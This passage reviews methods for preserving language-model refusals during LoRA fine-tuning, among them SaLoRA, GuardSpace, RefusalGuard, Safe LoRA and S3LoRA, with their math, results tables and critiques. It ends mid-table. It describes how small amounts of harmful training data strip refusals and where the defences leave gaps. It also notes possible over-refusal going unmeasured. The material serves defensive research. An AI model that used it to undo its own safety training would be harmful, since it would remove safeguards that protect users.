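Penalties on opening words and refusal tokens apply to the task's own examples, and developers hope that refusals of harmful prompts survive as well. A developer who has a few hundred harmful prompts can try to preserve those refusals directly. Before fine-tuning, the developer runs the prompts through the aligned model and records the activations. The developer then restricts the task update so that it changes those activations as little as possible.

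The methods below aim to minimise the task loss while keeping responses to harmful prompts almost unchanged, which is the constrained problem from the first section. Nobody can list every harmful prompt, and checking even a sample of responses at each training step would be slow. The methods therefore replace the constraint with a condition on individual layers, which a developer can impose with matrix algebra.

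### How a projection protects one input and not another

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which take an activation vector x and compute Wx. Fine-tuning adds ΔW to W, so the layer then computes Wx + ΔWx. If ΔWx is zero, the layer's output for that x is unchanged. If this is true at every layer for every activation that a harmful prompt produces in the aligned model, the first layer's output stays the same, so the second layer receives the same input and gives the same output, and so on up to the final probabilities.

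Let the columns of a matrix X be the harmful activations entering one layer. A *null-space projection* uses a matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector perpendicular to all those columns. PX is therefore zero, so an update of the form ΔW·P doesn't change the layer's outputs for those activations, whatever values training gives to ΔW.

Take a layer with two inputs, one output and weights (1, 2). A harmful prompt produces the activation h = (1, 1), for which the output is 3. A task prompt produces t = (1, 0), for which the output is 1, and the task needs it to be 3. Adding (2, 0) to the weights achieves this but also raises the output for h from 3 to 5. The projector for h is

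P = I − hhᵀ/(hᵀh), with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

P turns the update (2, 0) into (1, −1). The output for h is now 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, as before, and the output for t is 2, halfway to the target. Training can make up the difference with a larger update. Once the unprojected update reaches (4, 0), P turns it into (2, −2), and both outputs are 3.

If the task activation had pointed the same way as h, say (2, 2), no projected update could have changed its output, so the model could not have learned the task at this layer. The projector also doesn't fully protect harmful activations that were missing from the sample. For example, the final update shifts the output for (1.1, 0.9) from 2.9 to 3.3. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which gives the update more directions for learning the task but also lets harmful prompts differ from the sample in more ways.

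### SaLoRA fixes some directions in a layer's output

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) first checked whether fine-tuning changes these activations. At each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish harmful prompts with safe responses from harmless material. When they applied the same classifiers to the model after LoRA fine-tuning, accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer.

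To prevent this, they took about 300 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions, and paired each with a safe response. They ran the pairs through the aligned model and collected each linear layer's outputs, WX. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of WX gives a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the outputs point along them. Li and colleagues kept the top 32 as the columns of a matrix U and formed the fixed safety module

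C = I − UUᵀ.

Multiplying a vector by C removes its component along those 32 directions. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, that leaves 4,064 directions for the task. C stays frozen while the LoRA matrices B and A train, and the layer computes

Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x,

where B₀ and A₀ are the starting values of B and A. Subtracting their product makes the model start out identical to the aligned one.

C acts on the update's output, whereas P in the example above acts on its input. With C in place, fine-tuning cannot move any prompt's output along the protected directions, but it can still move a harmful prompt's output in other directions. If that output is (3, 0) and the first axis is protected, fine-tuning can change it to (3, 2) but not (2, 0). SaLoRA therefore does not satisfy the original constraint, even for the prompts in its sample. Li and colleagues derive C from a bound on the overlap between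 the update's outputs and the original ones. Bounding this overlap limits interference with the existing safety signal but not the total change.

C also blocks part of the gradient, which makes the task harder to learn. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues therefore choose starting values suited to the task. They run some task data through the layer, find the 32 strongest output directions and put them in a matrix T. They also decompose the weights themselves and keep the strongest r components, with left directions L, right directions R and sizes S. They then set

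B₀ = TTᵀL√S and A₀ = √S Rᵀ.

The product of the two starting matrices is the strongest part of the original weights, limited to the output directions that the task uses. Sharing √S between the matrices keeps them similar in size. After training, the developer multiplies C into B, so the saved adapter needs no extra large matrix. The file is still twice the size of an ordinary LoRA because it includes the starting values. Preparation took about seven minutes, compared with three hours of training.

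Li and colleagues trained four models on Alpaca for one epoch and tested them on the AdvBench prompts that they had not used to build C. Llama Guard 3 was the judge. The table gives the share of unsafe responses:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA, rank 16 / rank 32 | SaLoRA, rank 16 / rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% / 31.7% | 3.5% / 4.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% / 13.8% | 2.9% / 3.5% |
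| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% / 8.7% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% / 71.7% | 31.7% / 36.5% |

The layer classifiers also worked about as well after SaLoRA as before it, which supports the proposed mechanism. However, the test prompts and the prompts used to compute C both come from AdvBench, so the results are weak evidence about kinds of harm that AdvBench does not cover. Mistral became safer than it was before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that its safety features grew stronger relative to others, but the model may have begun to refuse more requests of every kind. They do not report the over-refusal test needed to check this.

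At rank 16, Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned with SaLoRA averaged 62.9% on eight commonsense benchmarks, and 0.0% of its responses were unsafe. With plain LoRA, it averaged 59.2%, and 7.8% were unsafe. SaLoRA also had the higher average at ranks 32 and 64, but nearly all of that advantage comes from HellaSwag, where plain LoRA scored only about 30%. The two methods scored roughly the same on the other seven benchmarks, so SaLoRA's constraint did little harm to accuracy but probably did not improve reasoning in general.

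### GuardSpace fixes the output for harmful inputs

Zhang and colleagues put the projector on the input side in their method, GuardSpace. They run 520 harmful prompts through the aligned model, collect the activations X entering each linear layer, and compute M = XXᵀ. Each eigenvector of M is a direction in the layer's input space, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the harmful activations point that way. An eigenvalue of zero means that they have no component in that direction at all. The projector P keeps only the zero-eigenvalue directions, and the layer computes

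(W − B₀A₀P)x + BAPx.

For every activation in X, both terms containing P are zero, so the output is Wx however B and A change.

In practice the guarantee is probably only approximate. At ten tokens each, 520 prompts supply 5,200 activation vectors, enough to span all 4,096 input dimensions of a typical layer in Llama-2-7B. No eigenvalue is then exactly zero, so an implementation has to treat small ones as zero. The sample also covers only prompts. Keeping their activations unchanged preserves the probabilities for the first token of the response, but every token the model then writes produces new activations that are not in X. SaLoRA, by contrast, builds its module from samples that include safe responses.

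GuardSpace chooses starting values that keep training away from the weights that matter most for harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues decompose the product WM and then undo the multiplication by M, which gives W as a sum of components ordered by their effect on harmful activations. The 128 weakest components become the starting values of B and A, and the rest stay frozen. To check that the weak components matter little for refusal, they deleted up to 1,024 of them without further training. The attack success rate on AdvBench stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%.

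They then tested the two parts separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training data were 1,000 examples, of which 900 came from GSM8K and 100 were harmful. A moderation classifier measured the share of unsafe responses:

| Version | Unsafe responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, no fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Plain LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Starting values only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
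| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Full GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides nearly all the protection, while the starting values mainly help accuracy. The comparison with plain LoRA isn't quite even, though, because plain LoRA trains at rank 8 and GuardSpace starts from 128 components.

Protection also depends on having enough harmful prompts. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of responses were unsafe, but the rate levelled off at 4% to 6% above about 220 prompts. The choice of prompt collection mattered less, as AdvBench prompts worked about as well as the default set. The paper calls the default set RealToxicityPrompts, but the citation and link lead to SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests.

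When Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA in this setting, it did worse than every baseline they list, so they left it out of their tables. SaLoRA's output-side projection could be the cause, because it lets harmful examples in the data change the model's outputs on harmful prompts. Poor tuning of the reproduction could also explain the result, and without figures we can't tell which explanation is right.

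### RefusalGuard penalises movement along refusal directions

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave all the model's weights frozen and train small modules that edit its activations, a technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). At chosen layers and token positions, a module replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Vh + b − Rh),

where R and V are thin trained matrices and b is a trained vector. The edit h′ − h does the job that the weight update does in LoRA.

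Before training, Asif and Amiri extract several refusal directions at each edited layer instead of the single direction that Arditi and colleagues used. They call the set of all combinations with non-negative coefficients a refusal cone. With perpendicular unit vectors spanning the cone as the columns of a matrix D, the training loss becomes

task loss + λ × average of ‖DDᵀ(h′ − h)‖².

DDᵀ picks out the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. The penalty grows with the square of that part's size, and edits in other directions are not penalized. The penalty is averaged over the training examples, which need not include harmful prompts. Like SaLoRA, RefusalGuard protects certain output directions for all inputs, but it only discourages movement along them, so a large enough gradient from the task loss can outweigh the penalty.

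Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the penalty and measured the cosine similarity between harmful prompts' activations and the projection of those activations onto the original refusal directions. Without the penalty, the similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and ASR rose from 7% to 41%. With the penalty, the similarity ended at 0.84 and ASR at 12%. Raising λ in steps from 0 to 0.5 lowered the final ASR each time, eventually to 7%, while a utility score fell from 0.781 to 0.749.

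These results fit the idea that fine-tuning weakens refusal by moving activations away from the refusal directions. They don't show that those directions in particular need protection, because Asif and Amiri report no control with a penalty on random directions. Such a control matters because Bach and Tran's experiment with random tokens also left the model safer than plain LoRA.

### Small amounts of harmful data

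Zhang and colleagues varied how many of their 1,000 GSM8K training examples were harmful. With 50 harmful examples, 40.8% of the model's test responses were unsafe after plain LoRA and 1.2% after GuardSpace. With 200, the rates were 60.0% and 2.4%, at almost the same accuracy. Plain LoRA's rate was 56.0% with 100 harmful examples but only 34.0% with 150, so individual runs vary widely and differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between plain LoRA and GuardSpace is far too large for this variation to explain.

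GuardSpace also kept the unsafe share low on other tasks and models when a tenth of the training data was harmful. On SST-2 the unsafe share fell from 48.0% with plain LoRA to 1.2%, and on AG News from 17.6% to 2.4%. Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, trained on GSM8K, had unsafe shares of 3.2% and 2.8%, against 30.0% and 50.0% with plain LoRA. However, the GSM8K training lowered Gemma's accuracy from 77.2% to about 70% with either method, so there was no task improvement to preserve.

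The strongest baseline in these tests was AsFT, which penalises the parts of an update that depart from the line between the pretrained and aligned weights. Its share of unsafe responses rose from 7.2% with 50 harmful examples to 20.8% with 200. AsFT gave almost no protection in Wang and colleagues' retest on Llama-3.1-8B, so a method's rank in one set-up does not reliably predict its rank in another.

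Asif and Amiri used a harsher test with much less data. They trained five models on ten synthetic harmful examples and nothing else, then measured ASR on three collections of harmful prompts (AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench). Each ASR entry gives the range across the three:

| Model | ASR, plain LoRA | ASR, RepBend | ASR, RefusalGuard | GSM8K accuracy, plain LoRA / RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
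| Gemma-2-2B | 70.6–78.0% | 16.5–21.0% | 1.9–6.7% | 65.6% / 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0–79.0% | 11.5–16.0% | 1.1–2.8% | 72.5% / 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.0–75.0% | 10.5–14.5% | 0.9–2.0% | 76.0% / 67.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.5–74.0% | 13.0–17.5% | 1.3–3.0% | 70.5% / 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.5–76.0% | 9.0–13.0% | 0.8–1.8% | 78.0% / 69.0% |

RepBend trains a model to keep its activations on safe text apart from those on unsafe text. Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert the activations that lead to harmful output. Its attack success rates, 19.5% to 35.0%, were between those of RepBend and plain LoRA. Larger models were no more resistant to plain LoRA than smaller ones.

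The paper's other measurements cast doubt on RefusalGuard's low ASR. A separate harmfulness score rated 12% to 36% of its responses at or near the most harmful level. For Qwen2.5-7B on DirectHarm4, the refusal rate was 97.5%, yet 36% of responses were rated highly harmful. A refusal is unlikely to be highly harmful, so at least one of the two measures must be wrong for many responses. If the harmfulness score is right, RefusalGuard protects far less than the ASR indicates.

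The accuracy figures have problems too. On GSM8K, exact match is often higher than accuracy (64.4% against 55.2% for Gemma-2-2B with RefusalGuard), although Asif and Amiri describe it as the stricter measure. GSM8K accuracy was nine to ten points lower with RefusalGuard than with plain LoRA, after training that contained no mathematics. Asif and Amiri call this a controlled trade-off between safety and utility. Their results tables leave out the original aligned models, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap is ability lost with RefusalGuard, or how close its ASR is to the original models' ASR.

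### Harmless data

The same paper tests RefusalGuard on fewer models with harmless data. Asif and Amiri trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, and Llama alone on medical questions (MedQA) and general instructions (OpenOrca):

| Model and training data | ASR, plain LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, plain LoRA / RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 39.0–46.0% | 5.0–7.0% | 78.0% / 74.3% |
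| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 34.0–39.0% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% / 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 33.0–38.0% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% / 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenOrca | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% / 80.4% |

This looks like a good trade for an honest developer, who loses two to four points of accuracy but lowers the ASR by roughly 30 to 40 points. But plain LoRA weakened safety much more here than in other tests on harmless GSM8K data, where Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 3.3% and Zhang and colleagues found 8.8% of responses unsafe. Aggressive training settings could explain the difference, but Asif and Amiri don't report the learning rate or the number of epochs. The harmfulness score again conflicts with the ASR, with 24% to 30% of RefusalGuard's responses at or near the most harmful level.

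On harmless GSM8K data, plain LoRA raised the unsafe share only from 2.4% to 8.8%. GuardSpace kept it at 2.8%, with slightly higher accuracy than plain LoRA. AsFT kept it at 2.4%, but its accuracy was nearly three points lower than GuardSpace's. The case for GuardSpace is therefore strongest for a fine-tuning service that can't be sure its customers' data are clean. In the SaLoRA experiments, fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data did more damage to safety, and SaLoRA clearly reduced it. None of the three papers reports over-refusal, so the developer would still have to check that the model answers ordinary questions.

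### Fisher information as a guide to sensitive weights

SaLoRA, GuardSpace and RefusalGuard all use harmful prompts to determine what to protect. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) presents AlignGuard-LoRA, which uses gradients instead. The *Fisher information matrix* F is the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ over training examples, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. A small change in the weights affects the loss most along the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. If F has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the average squared change in the loss is about nine times as large for a small step along the first axis as for an equal step along the second.

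Das and colleagues keep the directions that account for about 80% of the sum of the eigenvalues and treat them as critical to alignment. They split the LoRA update into the part along those directions and the remainder, and penalise the first part in proportion to F. Further penalties stabilise the remainder and discourage overlap between the two parts.

The choice of loss is questionable because L is the loss on the new task, so F identifies weights that matter for that task. When researchers use Fisher information to prevent forgetting, they normally compute it on the old skill, which here would be refusing harmful prompts. Das and colleagues reply with an experiment on DriftCheck, their set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts, in which updates along directions with larger eigenvalues reduced refusals more. But a direction to which the loss is very sensitive may affect most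 of a model's behaviour, including refusal.

Das and colleagues also claim that AlignGuard-LoRA reduces alignment drift by up to 50%. They base this on a heatmap of refusal accuracy and toxicity for one Llama 3 model after training on ten tasks. Their tables give only indirect support. One table reports refusal drift of 13.2%, 9.1% and 7.4% for three versions of the penalty on the remainder, but has no row for plain LoRA. Elsewhere they say that removing all the components lowers refusal rates by 21% to 23%. If the runs are comparable, the penalty versions would reduce drift by between about 40% and two-thirds, which is compatible with the claim. From another table, of loss on ordinary pretraining text, they derive a reduction of 20% to 38% in the size of forgetting, but this does not measure the loss of refusals.

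### Repeated rounds and models already fine-tuned

Developers often fine-tune a model more than once, for example when new data arrive. Das and colleagues cite studies in which later training on harmless tasks undid earlier safety training. The experiments with SaLoRA, GuardSpace and RefusalGuard each cover only one round of fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from a longer GuardSpace run, where ASR on the HEx-PHI prompts stayed close to its starting level through eight epochs. Without the projector, ASR rose above 20% after six or seven epochs. But that run tested more training on the same dataset, and a new task could change the weights in different directions.

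The algebra suggests that a developer should use the projector computed from the original aligned model in both rounds of fine-tuning. The total update is then (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)P, which still has zero effect on the sampled harmful activations. For harmful prompts outside the sample, the small errors from each round can add up. Recomputing the projector after the first round would preserve the model's behavior at that point, including any loss of refusals. A single round of ordinary fine-tuning between the two would remove the guarantee.

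The developer must also control the training run and have access to the model's internal activations. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can do both, but its customers usually cannot. The few hundred harmful prompts are easy to obtain.

None of the three methods can repair a model that has already lost its refusals, because each uses the model at the start of training as its reference. If that model answers a harmful prompt, a projector built from its activations helps preserve the harmful answer. A developer who still has the aligned weights can instead subtract them from the fine-tuned weights and project the resulting update after training, as Safe LoRA does.

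## Projecting a finished update toward the aligned weights: Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA corrects a LoRA update after training has finished. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's to get a safety vector, and treats the difference as showing the directions in which alignment training moved the weights. Where a task update departs too far from those directions, the method replaces it with its projection onto them. The correction uses no data or further training, but the developer needs both the pretrained and aligned weights. Many open model families include both, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat.

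### The correction step by step

For each weight matrix to which LoRA added an update ΔW = BA, Safe LoRA computes

V = W_aligned − W_pretrained.

The columns of V span a set of directions in the layer's output. The exact projector onto those directions is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

ĈΔW keeps the part of the update that lies along those directions and discards the rest. Safe LoRA then compares the update before and after projection by their cosine similarity,

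⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖).

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the results, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, ĈΔW replaces ΔW; otherwise the update is unchanged. The developer can also choose a number K and project the K layers with the lowest similarity. A "layer" here is a single weight matrix, and each transformer block has several.

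### The cheaper formula

Computing the inverse took about 2.2 seconds per projector in Hsu and colleagues' test. They therefore use

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

which took less than a hundredth of a second.

Let V be the column vector (2, 0). VᵀV is 4, and VVᵀ has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). The exact projector therefore has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and it turns an update of (3, 5) into (3, 0). Since ‖V‖ is 2, the approximation VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes less compute, has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and it turns the same update into (6, 0). It removes the second component but doubles the first. Applying it again would give (12, 0), whereas applying a true projection again changes nothing. Dividing VVᵀ by ‖V‖² instead would give the exact projector for this V.

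For a full matrix, the cheaper formula scales each direction differently. C multiplies the update's component along the i-th output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value of V. Suppose V has 4,096 singular values, all equal to 1. Then ‖V‖ is 64, and applying C shrinks every component to 1/64 of its size, which nearly deletes the layer's update.

Hsu and colleagues justify the formula by its speed and results. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmfulness score of 1.055 with this faster formula and 1.18 with the exact one, on the scale from 1 to 5. The model scored 6.34 with the faster formula and 5.96 with the exact one on MT-Bench, a set of general questions that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10. When the model was trained on Alpaca, the two formulas gave almost equal scores.

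If V is square and invertible, the exact formula V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ simplifies to the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. The attention matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square, and the difference between two trained matrices is normally invertible. Yet the projector lowered the harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.18, so it can't have been the identity. Rounding errors in the inversion might explain this discrepancy. In any case, the main results come from the faster formula, which is closer to shrinking the update unevenly than to projecting it.

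### The 2024 experiments

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on harmful prompts from the 11 categories in the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. One training set held only 100 harmful examples. Another combined those examples with 1,000 Samsum dialogues, for which the researchers measured word overlap with the reference summaries (ROUGE-1). The remaining sets were harmless. Each cell below gives the value before fine-tuning, after plain LoRA and after Safe LoRA:

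| Model and training data | Harmfulness score | ASR | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful only | 1.06 → 4.66 → 1.06 | 3.0% → 95.8% → 3.0% | MT-Bench 6.31 → 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Samsum and harmful | 1.06 → 2.63 → 1.30 | 3.0% → 45.5% → 8.8% | ROUGE-1 34.0 → 50.7 → 49.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Samsum only | 1.06 → 1.27 → 1.06 | 3.0% → 9.7% → 3.9% | ROUGE-1 34.0 → 49.6 → 51.0 |
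| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 1.06 → 2.25 → 1.09 | 3.0% → 86.7% → 6.7% | MT-Bench 6.31 → 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful only | 1.10 → 4.64 → 1.10 | 7.3% → 94.9% → 6.4% | MT-Bench 5.18 → 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Samsum and harmful | 1.10 → 1.65 → 1.27 | 6.4% → 20.6% → 10.3% | ROUGE-1 28.7 → 49.4 → 49.0 |
| Gemma, Samsum and harmful | 1.03 → 3.80 → 2.21 | 2.1% → 93.3% → 32.4% | ROUGE-1 32.4 → 50.0 → 46.5 |

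The results on purely harmful data look the best, but they are the least informative because the update contained nothing worth keeping, so deleting all of it would have worked just as well. In those runs Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, and the scores returned almost exactly to those of the original model. The same happened after full fine-tuning, where they projected the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights.

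The Samsum runs are a better test because the model had a task to learn. With τ at 0.35, Safe LoRA projected only 7 of Llama 2's 64 adapted matrices. This removed most of the damage to refusal and gave up only 0.9 points of a task-score gain of nearly 17. Llama 3 needed projections in about 35% of its layers, and Gemma still complied with nearly a third of the harmful prompts. When the models were fine-tuned on Samsum alone, Safe LoRA undid Llama 2's smaller loss of safety without lowering its task score. Llama 3 and Gemma had lost almost no safety on these harmless dialogues, so Safe LoRA had little to repair.

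On Alpaca, ASR was 86.7% but the average harmfulness score was 2.25, so many responses lacked a refusal phrase without being very harmful. The comparison with other safeguards on this dataset is also uneven, because Hsu and colleagues' baseline of mixing safety examples into the training data used only ten among about 50,000. Its ASR stayed at 80%. On the Samsum mixture, where ten examples were a larger share, that baseline had a harmfulness score of 1.32 on Llama 2 and 1.24 on Llama 3, about the same as Safe LoRA.

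The developer also has to decide how many layers to project. Hsu and colleagues raised the number from 7 to 18 and then 34 as the harmful share of the Samsum mixture rose from 10% to 30% and 50%. ASR stayed between 8.8% and 12%, while plain LoRA's reached 80.9% at the highest share. A fine-tuning service wouldn't know the harmful share in advance, so it would have to test several thresholds on harmful prompts and on the task. Tuning the method therefore requires data, even though computing the projection doesn't. Vishnubhotla and colleagues later re-tested Safe LoRA and found that it made Llama models safer but less accurate, with mixed results on Qwen.

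### Does the difference represent safety?

Like other safety vectors of this kind, V also includes the effects of instruction tuning, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. An update could therefore resemble V because it changes the model's tone or answer format, not its refusals. A useful task update could also differ from V only because alignment training never covered the task.

To check their choice of V, Hsu and colleagues built a second version, replacing the pretrained model with the aligned model fine-tuned on a few harmful examples. This version should contain less instruction following, since the harmful fine-tuning mainly removes refusals. Both versions gave nearly the same harmfulness scores. However, the test used an update from purely harmful training, where almost any strong shrinking of the update would restore safety. Replacing V with a random matrix of the same size would have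 been a better check, but the paper reports no such run.

The aligned model also has to be safe enough for its difference from the unaligned model to be useful. *SafeMERGE* (2025), a paper on combining fine-tuned models with safer ones, reports that the standard instruction-tuned Qwen-2 was not sufficient for building the safety subspace, but a version trained further on 500 safety examples was.

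A more basic problem is that the projection ignores the update's sign, so it keeps movement in both directions along a line. In the toy example, the update (−2, 0) equals −V, so adding it to the aligned weights gives back the pretrained weights and removes all of the alignment training. Safe LoRA would leave this update unchanged because its similarity to its own projection is 1. A LoRA update usually can't reverse all of V because its rank is too low, but it could reverse V's strongest component and pass the test in the same way. SaLoRA takes the opposite approach and blocks changes along its protected directions. Safe LoRA can work only if harmful updates mostly fall outside V's main directions. The 2024 results suggest that they do for some models but don't explain why. Researchers also dispute whether safety occupies a separate subspace.

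### Removing layers: Safe Pruning LoRA

Projection leaves a modified update in the layers that the method has identified as unsafe. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, remove those updates entirely, so that the affected layers return to their aligned weights. They also replace cosine similarity, which they consider unreliable for matrices with so many entries, with a measure based on the distance

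d = ‖ΔW − ĈΔW‖.

The method subtracts the average distance from each layer's d, multiplies the result by the range of the distances, and divides by their interquartile range, the spread of the middle half. It then removes the updates from the ten layers with the highest results. If the average and the two measures of spread cover all layers, as the formulas suggest, this rescaling does not change the order, so the ten layers are those with the largest d. Unlike cosine similarity, d grows with the size of the update, so large updates are more likely to be removed. The method also relies on the exact projector, so it has the same problem with square matrices.

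Ao and colleagues compared removal with Safe LoRA and with a version that projects the layers their measure selects. The table gives ASR, again counted by refusal phrases:

| Model and training data | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | Selected layers projected | Selected layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Samsum and harmful | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Samsum and harmful | 22.5% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
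| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Samsum and harmful | 23.5% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-7B-it, Samsum and harmful | 70.5% | 33.6% | 29.7% | 25.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca and harmful | 80.8% | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca only | 25.2% | 7.4% | 5.9% | 4.6% |

Removing the layers did not hurt the summaries. ROUGE-1 on the four Samsum runs was between 0.2 points below and 2.5 points above plain LoRA. Except on Gemma, removing the selected layers gave almost the same ASR as projecting them, as one would expect if projection already shrinks an update close to zero. The improvement over Safe LoRA therefore comes mostly from the choice of layers. Safe LoRA mainly chose layers in the first and last blocks, whereas the distance measure chose layers throughout the network.

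Ao and colleagues' gains over Safe LoRA are mostly two to four points, and some of their other figures are hard to interpret. One harmfulness score is 0.79, although the scale starts at 1. Removing the LoRA updates from 20 layers of Llama 2 instead of 10 raised ASR from 6.9% to 8.6%, even though removing every update would restore the original model's 5.2%. They also report responses about 12% faster than the original model's. A model that keeps some LoRA updates can't run faster than one with none, so shorter responses are a more likely explanation.

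### Working without the pretrained weights: S3LoRA

Developers don't always have a matching pair of models, because some organisations release only one version and other models have gone through several rounds of training. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that handles images, builds on LLaVA, which in turn builds on a Llama model. The difference between two Llama checkpoints doesn't capture the later training that produced LLaVA-Med. *S3LoRA* (Ao and Rumchurn, 2025) therefore examines only the LoRA update.

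They decompose each layer's update and compute a sharpness index from its singular values,

σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_h),

where σ₁ is the largest. An update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has an index of 0.8, and one with 4, 3 and 3 has an index of 0.4. S3LoRA deletes the updates of the ten layers with the highest index. Before the decomposition, it normalises rows and columns to limit the influence of extreme entries, and afterwards it multiplies all the singular values by the same number to restore the update's overall size. That last step has practically no effect on the index, because the number cancels out. A very small update and a very large one can therefore have the same sharpness.

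Ao and Rumchurn argue that a sharp update, meaning one concentrated in a single direction, is more likely to make the model's output unstable. They acknowledge that the link between sharpness and safety risk is an assumption. A task that depends on one simple change, such as always answering in a fixed format, might produce a sharp update that does no harm.

On Alpaca, S3LoRA lowered the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 25.3% to 4.8%, compared with 5.6% for Safe Pruning LoRA and 7.5% for Safe LoRA. On Samsum, it lowered Gemma-7B-it's ASR from 20.2% to 5.9%, compared with 6.1% and 8.2% for the same two methods. Gemma's task scores are doubtful, however, because all five of its ROUGE scores also appear in *Safe Pruning LoRA* as results for Llama-3-8B. An error in preparing the table could explain this, but until someone corrects or repeats the experiment, the scores are not good evidence that Gemma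 kept its performance on the task.

The paper is mainly about models that plan actions for software agents, and plain LoRA had not weakened refusal in these models. ASR was 3.7% before fine-tuning on planning examples and 2.4% afterwards. S3LoRA lowered it further to 1.2%, with almost no change in the task scores. On a second agent dataset, ASR was 22.1% before fine-tuning, 21.2% after it and 16.3% with S3LoRA. These runs show that deleting ten layers does little harm to planning, but they don't test whether it can repair lost refusals. Neither the S3LoRA paper nor the Safe Pruning LoRA paper compares its method with deleting ten randomly chosen layers, which would show how much the selection matters.

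### Shrinking the update by degrees: CSULoRA

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also uses the difference V, but does not classify each layer as safe or unsafe. It finds the strongest directions of V on both the input and output sides of a layer, keeping enough to account for 95% of V's squared size. Because it keeps only these directions, the projectors, P_L for outputs and P_R for inputs, need not reduce to the identity.

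The projectors split the original update ΔW₀ into four blocks. The first, P_L ΔW₀ P_R, lies within V's main directions on both sides. Two blocks match V on one side only, and the last matches it on neither. CSULoRA then looks for the update ΔW that minimises

½‖ΔW − ΔW₀‖² + ½ Σ λ_b ‖ΔW_b‖²,

where ΔW_b is the part of ΔW in block b and the sum covers every block except the first. The first term keeps the new update close to the old one, and the second penalises whatever lies outside V's directions. Because the blocks are perpendicular, each has its own solution. The first block stays unchanged, and each of the others shrinks by the factor 1/(1 + λ_b).

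The penalty depends on how much of the update a block contains. If E_b is the block's squared size, then

λ_b = E_b / (E_first + 0.05 × E_total).

Suppose the first block has 10% of the total, the two mixed blocks have 10% each and the last block has 70%. The denominator is 10 + 5 = 15. The last block has a penalty of 70/15, or about 4.7, and shrinks to 18% of its size, while the mixed blocks shrink to 60%. Even a block that contains the entire update keeps about 5% of its size. Finally, CSULoRA converts the result back to the original LoRA rank, so the adapter file stays the same size.

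Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two models on 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions, mixed with 1,000 harmful ones. They measured ASR on AdvBench and the task on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a response meets stated requirements. They also reran several earlier methods. Each cell gives task accuracy, then ASR:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
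|---|---|---|
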